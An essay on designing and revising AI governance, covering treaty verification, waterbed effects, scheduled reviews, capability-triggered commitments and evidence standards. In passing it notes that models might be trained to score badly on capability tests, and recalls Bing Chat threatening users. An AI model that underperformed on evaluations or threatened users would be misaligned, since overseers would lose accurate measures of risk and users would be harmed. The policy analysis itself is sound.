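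Suppose a treaty has ten clauses and inspectors judge each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. A country that obeyed them all would pass every check only 60% of the time. If its rival treated any apparent violation as a reason to leave, a treaty with one clause would be much more likely to last.

The usual reply is that a simple rule is easier to satisfy without reducing the danger. Nvidia, for example, designed a slower chip to fit the export limits. A treaty can also set different responses for different clauses. An unexplained stock of chips could justify sanctions, while doubts about a research project could lead only to another inspection.

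Simple plans can also seem to depend on less than they do. Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures in a report and prefer a halt. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* interprets them as saying that a halt depends on the fewest conditions. If each condition independently has an 80% chance of being met, a plan that needs two succeeds 64% of the time and one that needs five succeeds 33% of the time. But the number of conditions depends on how they are worded. "All major countries join and stay in" sounds like one condition but contains a separate one for each country. The post favours plans that cover several possible futures.

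### When added measures achieve little

A long list of measures can make a weak policy look thorough. Ten measures that each remove 2% of the remaining risk cut it by 18% in total, far less than one measure that halves it. The White House Accord, with its four voluntary layers, may be an example of a weak policy that looks thorough. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes Team Human, a new public movement whose only demand is an international agreement to slow AI down.

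Research can have the same problem. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that people often count work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. It also criticises safety benchmarks whose scores rise mainly because models become more capable. A company could report progress on a dozen such benchmarks without making any progress specific to safety.

These are good reasons to estimate what each measure adds. They don't show that one measure is enough, since a government can also exaggerate the effect of a single weak rule, such as a duty to report large training runs.

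Even a strong measure may add nothing if another policy already fixes the total it is meant to reduce. In the European Union's carbon market, companies trade allowances that each permit one tonne of carbon dioxide. Suppose a country closes coal plants that would have used ten million allowances. If the number of allowances is fixed, other companies can buy the unused ones and emit ten million tonnes elsewhere. Economists call this the waterbed effect.

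In 2013 Britain, then part of the European carbon market, added its own carbon price of about $25 a tonne. Ritz (2024), in *Overlapping climate policies*, quotes a newspaper's judgement that this made electricity companies switch rapidly from coal to gas and significantly cut emissions. But under a fixed European cap, the allowances Britain no longer needed could have let emissions rise just as much in other countries. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, find that some added policies complement a carbon market, while others raise total emissions. A national carbon price could raise them, for example, if it led a country to import electricity from much dirtier power stations abroad.

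AI regulation could produce a waterbed effect too. Suppose a government adopted the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling and set it at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month for each company. If the government then paid for better monitoring that halved a company's risk, the company could develop AI faster until its monthly risk was back at 1%, although this might shorten the dangerous period. Voluntary restraint has a similar weakness when chips are scarce, because a company that buys fewer chips leaves more for its competitors.

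Governments can solve this problem by adjusting the limit. The European Union now cancels some allowances when too many go unused. In an example from the Kleinman Center's *Has Europe's Emissions Trading Scheme Taken Away a Country's Ability to Reduce Emissions?*, the EU cancels four of every ten extra allowances, so closing the coal plants would cut total emissions by four million tonnes instead of none. An AI regulator could likewise lower the risk ceiling whenever a new safeguard made that achievable.

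### One organisation or the whole field?

A single organisation can be right to back one lever even when the field should back several. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that different institutions suit different kinds of work, and suggests that universities may be particularly good at working out the internal mechanisms of models. It also says research is especially valuable when it addresses risks that other approaches don't.

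Suppose, in the first allocation example, that other groups have already put two units into lever A and none into lever B. A small new organisation thinks A is 70% likely to be the lever that works. A little extra effort on A would raise the chance of success at a rate of 0.7 × e^(−2), or about 9 percentage points per unit. For B, the rate would be 30 points per unit. The organisation should therefore work on B, even though it thinks A is more likely to work. It has too little effort to gain anything by splitting it.

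AI companies already back somewhat different approaches. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contrasts DeepMind's strategy with OpenAI's focus on automating alignment research. DeepMind supports automation where feasible, but as a way to speed up research rather than as the main aim. It can adopt automated methods if they work, and its other research may still be useful if they disappoint.

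This division of labour doesn't happen automatically. Suppose ten groups each have 0.2 units of effort and each thinks lever A is 60% likely to be the one that works. If they all choose A without coordinating, the chance of success is 52%, compared with 63% if five of them choose B instead. Somebody, probably a large funder, has to keep track of what the whole field is doing.

Groups that work on a lever with a threshold have to coordinate even more closely. If five groups with 0.4 units each back a lever that needs two units, they have a 45% chance of success, but if one leaves, the other four have no chance.

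A national government can't use this division of labour to excuse a gap in its own policy. A research group can leave audits to others, but no private organisation can step in if a government neglects work that needs legal powers, such as inspecting data centres or blocking a release. Specialist advisers can each make the best case for their own lever, but officials have to compare those cases and also fund the levers that nobody argued for.

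## How should the mix be reassessed as AI changes?

The best mix of levers depends on facts that keep changing, such as how much compute a dangerous capability takes, how well tests reveal it, and how many governments would support a treaty. In the earlier example, a government is 70% sure of one lever, say compute limits, so it puts 1.4 of its two units of effort into them and 0.6 into evaluations. If better training methods then cut its confidence to 30%, the best split becomes 0.6 for compute limits and 1.4 for evaluations. Keeping the old split would give it a 54% chance of success instead of 66%. The government can correct the split only if someone notices the change and has the authority and money to act on it.

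### Rules with a review built in

IRGC (2018), a risk governance centre, defines planned adaptive regulation as writing a plan for future review and revision into a rule from the start. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) sets two conditions for it: the government must commit in advance to re-examine the policy from scratch, and it must make a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

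They examined 32 American initiatives to revisit existing rules and found only five that met both conditions. They could not confirm that six of the promised review cycles had ever taken place. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence. The highway safety agency published studies of how its past rules had worked, but there was no sign that it adjusted the rules as a result. A decade later, ACUS (2021), a US agency that studies how government makes rules, published a draft report that called the results of such reviews "episodic and limited" and suggested repeating them on a fixed schedule.

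The best-developed example is the American limit on soot, or fine particles in the air. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for major air pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research and an outside committee checks their summary before policy officials consider a new limit. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme on questions the next reviews of the soot limit would raise.

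These reviews changed what the government measured as well as how much it allowed. The first standard covered all airborne dust and smoke. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, the EPA focused on those under 10 micrometres across, and later on those under 2.5. AI thresholds may need a similar change. A review that could only raise or lower the European Union's training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would not help with a model that gains its most dangerous abilities at inference.

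The EPA most recently changed its PM2.5 limit in 2024, lowering it from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. According to *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026), the outside committee unanimously found the old limit inadequate, and most members favoured a limit between 8 and 10. The old limit had been in place since December 2012. McCray and colleagues found that the agency had often missed its five-year review deadlines and had started several reviews only after courts ordered it to.

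### How often is often enough?

AI policy could not wait so long. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If that rate held, task length would grow from the 27 hours that METR reported for public models to about 48 hours between quarterly reviews, or 270 hours between annual ones. Over the 18-month start-up period in the draft SAFE AI Act, it would grow to about 860 hours, which is about five months of full-time work.

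The time it takes to change a rule also matters, because just before a new rule takes effect, officials are still relying on evidence as old as the review interval plus the decision time.

| Reviews | Time to change the rule | Oldest evidence in use | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 1 month | 4 months | 2.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
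| Quarterly | 6 months | 9 months | 5.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Yearly | 1 month | 13 months | 12-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Yearly | 6 months | 18 months | 32-fold | 5.9-fold |

A regulator that reviews yearly and takes six months to decide reduces delay most by moving to quarterly reviews. After that, the main cause of delay is the six months it takes to decide.

As AI models become able to complete longer tasks, tests and safeguards designed for the models at one review may not suit the models at the next. Risk need not grow in proportion to task length, however. The risk of a biological weapon, for example, may depend on a laboratory skill that METR's largely software-based tasks leave out. Risk can also rise while task length stays the same, as when a developer publishes the weights of a model that it had offered only as a service.

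Some decisions should not be reopened every quarter. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware for counting operations inside AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. A government that kept starting and stopping such a project would never finish it. Frequent reviews also produce false alarms. If a regulator checks ten independent indicators every quarter, and each has a 10% chance of giving a false alarm, it will see at least one false alarm in about 65% of quarters. A sensible approach is therefore to collect readings often but set only a few dates on which long projects can be cancelled.

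### Five ways to build in revision

| Instrument | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | A regulator, after outside scientists report | Published research and studies commissioned for the review | Years for American air standards; AI would need months |
| Expiry date | The legislature, which must renew the rule | Whatever legislators ask for | On the date set, even if nobody decides anything |
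| Delegated power to change a threshold | In the EU, the European Commission | Changes in algorithms and hardware, with scientific advice | Months once the Commission acts, but with no deadline for acting |
| Commitment triggered by a capability | Usually the company that made it | The company's evaluations, sometimes with outside checks | At once, if the safeguards are ready |
| Compute minimums tied to capability scores | Officials | Scores on a combined index, from government or independent testers | Whenever testers produce a new score |

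Expiry dates, also called sunset clauses, force legislators to look at a rule again. American tax breaks for wind and solar power have them. Morgan (2018), in *Some Considerations in The Design of Adaptive Policies*, recommends them alongside mandatory reviews but warns that a policy's beneficiaries will fight to keep it. An AI safety rule has the opposite problem, because its benefits are spread across the public, while the companies that would gain from its expiry are few and well organised, and would only need to delay the renewal vote.

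An expiry date works better on a permission than on a restriction. If a company's licence to use its newest models for AI research expired every six months, the company would have to bring evidence to renew it, and the restriction would stay in place if the government deadlocked.

Delegated power lets a regulator update a rule without a new law. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and must do so when technical progress makes that necessary, according to its *Article 51* page. The European Parliament and the member states' Council then have three months to object, which either can extend to six. However, Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

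Regulators may not use their legal powers to act quickly. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and European governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that may need the stricter duties, whatever its training compute. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, more than three months after the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

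Capability-triggered commitments, the if-then promises in companies' safety policies, let people agree on a rule even if they expect AI to develop differently. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, explains that someone who thinks a dangerous ability is decades away has little reason to object to a safeguard that applies only if the ability appears. Painter, who leads METR's policy work, has also seen companies hire more security and safety staff because of these commitments, since a missing safeguard could delay a new model.

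The commitments depend on tests that can show a model lacks the ability, and Painter warned in February 2025 that such tests were getting harder to make. Painter suggested that some triggers might have to rely on other evidence, such as incident reports or data on how people use the models. The same company also tends to run the tests, judge the results and control the wording of the commitments. All twelve company policies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include terms for updating the policy.

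The AI Futures Project wants the government to learn to measure frontier capabilities, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and to use the scores to adjust the minimum shares of compute that companies must devote to serving customers and to safety research. Independent testers could examine models that companies use only internally. Keeping some of the benchmarks private would make it harder for companies to train their models specifically to score well on them.

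Suppose, for example, that such a rule let companies use 15% of their compute for capabilities research and halved this share for every ten points the index rose. If five points still correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, ten points now take about seven months. The share would fall to 7.5% after seven months and to just under 4% after fourteen. If progress slowed, the cuts would come later. Even if a company's total compute doubled every six months, its research compute would grow by only about 12% over seven months, whereas under a fixed percentage it would more than double.

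The score is the weak point. If testers scored the best model five points too low, the next cut would come 3.6 months late, so companies would gain by hiding their best model or training it to do badly on the test.

### What if officials weaken the rule when it starts to bind?

If officials can revise a rule, companies can lobby them to weaken it. They will lobby hardest when the rule begins to cost them money, which is also when it begins to restrain them. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which shows that companies can also weaken the rules they set for themselves.

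Leaving a scheduled review out of a law doesn't prevent changes to it, since legislators can amend any law. EU legislators postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through an ordinary amendment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes this partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and didn't publish their first standard until October 2026. With a scheduled review, legislators could have identified the delay earlier and considered a narrower remedy than postponing all the duties.

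The soot limit has faced a harder test. In 2025 the EPA, under President Trump, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the agency's own limit from the year before. *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule* (Daly, 2026) reports that the agency accused its previous leaders of exceeding their authority and ignoring the cost to businesses. The court unanimously refused the request in June 2026. The following month, another court ruled that the EPA had broken the law by failing to carry out the limit, and gave it until early 2027 to identify the areas with too much soot (Silva, 2026, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*).

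So a scheduled review did not prevent an attempt to undo its result. The limit survived because outsiders could enforce it in court, a protection that a company's voluntary commitment lacks. But agencies are slow to adopt and update rules, which Gaudet and Marchant, in *Administrative Law Tools for More Adaptive and Responsive Regulation*, blame on procedural requirements, demands for evidence and court challenges. The procedures that stop a government from quickly weakening an AI limit would also stop it from quickly tightening the limit when a new model turned out to be dangerous.

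One solution is to make tightening easier than loosening. For example, a regulator could tighten a limit for six months after a single bad reading, but loosen it only after two good readings in a row and with an outside panel's agreement. If each reading is wrong 10% of the time and errors are independent, the regulator would tighten needlessly after 10% of the readings that should have been good. When a limit should stay in place, two readings in a row would both be wrongly good only 1% of the time. But over ten quarterly readings that should all have been good, there would be a 65% chance of at least one needless restriction, so the rule needs a workable way to lift restrictions imposed by mistake.

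A law that sets a compute threshold should state the rule's purpose, because that purpose determines whether raising the threshold loosens the rule or merely updates it. Bertuzzi notes that experts including Yoshua Bengio also want a rebuttal mechanism, which would let a developer show that a model above the threshold is harmless. The Commission would then not have to raise the threshold for everyone.

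Legislators can also set triggers before anyone knows which company will reach them first. These triggers have to cover uncertain results, such as Anthropic's estimate of a speedup just below its twofold threshold. A rule could apply as soon as the upper end of an estimate's plausible range passes the threshold.

Outside reviewers make it harder to slant the evidence. In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified, one group assessed the evidence and another decided what to do about it. One example is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. Cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in 1974, and critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting the board's advice on fixing them. Congress then made the board independent of the transport department. It has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport,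 and the authorities have carried out over 80% of them. A similar board for AI could investigate serious incidents and call for a review before the next scheduled one.

Companies may resist adjustable rules because they need to plan. When Morgan's group proposed regularly revising the rules for storing carbon dioxide underground, it dismayed industry representatives who had long complained about inflexible regulation. They asked for "a regulation that is fixed that we can plan to". They became supportive once they heard that most existing permits would keep their original terms.

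A similar exemption for AI models already on the market would be riskier, because users can make a model more capable after its release. A compromise would exempt released models from new design requirements but still require companies to retest them and obey emergency orders.

### When demands for evidence delay action

A review can also fail if reviewers keep waiting for better evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence but argue that setting the standard too high leads governments to neglect some risks. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have not happened yet. Companies also hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023.

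A few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say the earlier successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Even if every flight had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 39%.

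Casper and colleagues also point to a history of industries using uncertainty to gain time. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. They see a similar argument in Newsom's call for rules based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. But many of the people who make this argument about AI have no commercial interest in delay.

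Casper and colleagues propose different remedies for substantive rules and process rules. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on releasing certain models. A process rule governs how they work, such as a duty to register a model or report incidents. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues also accept compute thresholds for process rules, since a mistake there means little more than extra paperwork.

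Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments, records of compute use and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while the United States and Britain had each adopted only one, a public institute to study AI risks. California and New York have since adopted some of the others. Casper and colleagues argue that these records have to be compulsory, because lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers when the documents could later be used against them in court.

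Process rules don't specify how strong the evidence must be to justify a substantive limit. Suppose convincing proof of a danger takes a year to collect and safeguards take another six months to build. At the current rate of progress, models would be far more capable by the time the safeguards were ready. Acting sooner, on weaker evidence, would sometimes restrict harmless models. Officials should therefore decide before each review what imperfect evidence would be enough to act on. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the result can delay action by asking for another study.

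### A review that officials could run

Each lever needs at least one indicator, and officials need to agree in advance on the reading at which they would move effort elsewhere. In a workable system, a standing panel of outside scientists with a legal right to see companies' data might publish the readings every quarter. The regulator would then have a month to act on them or explain publicly why it had not. Once a year, the government would reconsider how it divided money and staff between the levers.

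| Lever | What to measure | Reading that should shift effort | Where the effort should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute restrictions | The least compute anyone has needed to match a chosen level of capability | The requirement is less than ten times the cap | Research restrictions, evaluations and resilience |
| Evaluations | The time between an early sign and the dangerous ability, and the time needed to build safeguards | Safeguards would take longer | Limits that slow progress, and safeguards that apply before testing is complete |
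| Company governance | Whether companies act when they reach their own thresholds, and whether outside reviewers agree with them | A company weakens a threshold as it gets close, or a reviewer thinks the company has passed one and the company denies it | Binding law, and auditors whom the company doesn't choose |
| Technical safety research | Whether methods that worked on one generation of models also work on the next, including on models with deliberately planted flaws | They stop working | Slower capabilities research, and more compute for safety |
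| Societal resilience | The time defenders need to fix a weakness, and the time until open models can exploit it | Defenders need longer | Faster security updates, offline backups, and delays in publishing model weights |

These readings are judgements and also need revising. For example, the first gives officials about one year's warning if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, but about two years' warning if it falls threefold a year.

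Two of these readings had appeared by December 2026. AISI's hardest hacking test gave no early sign before a model beat it, and METR thought Anthropic's models might have passed a threshold, although the company's risk report said they had not. By the standards in the table, both are reasons to put more effort into slowing progress and into binding rules.

The reassessment should also take good results into account. If safety methods kept working on two successive generations of models, and outside testers confirmed this, a government could relax some of its limits on capabilities research. It should also identify the least useful measure at each annual review and consider ending it, because a regulator that only adds measures will eventually run out of staff.

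A government that has committed its whole budget to five-year programmes can't shift effort as AI changes, so it might keep a tenth of the money unassigned. Morgan also recommends hiring a "red team" to find ways around a new rule before it takes effect, and suggests offering business students a prize for gaming new electricity tariffs. A regulator could offer former employees of AI companies a similar prize for showing how a company might manipulate the indicators.

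If outside testers get less time, companies weaken their thresholds and safety teams lose compute in the same quarter, the likely cause is more intense competition between companies. Moving effort from one of these levers to another would then do little good. Reviewers should first consider measures that slow all competitors together, and resilience, which competition affects least.
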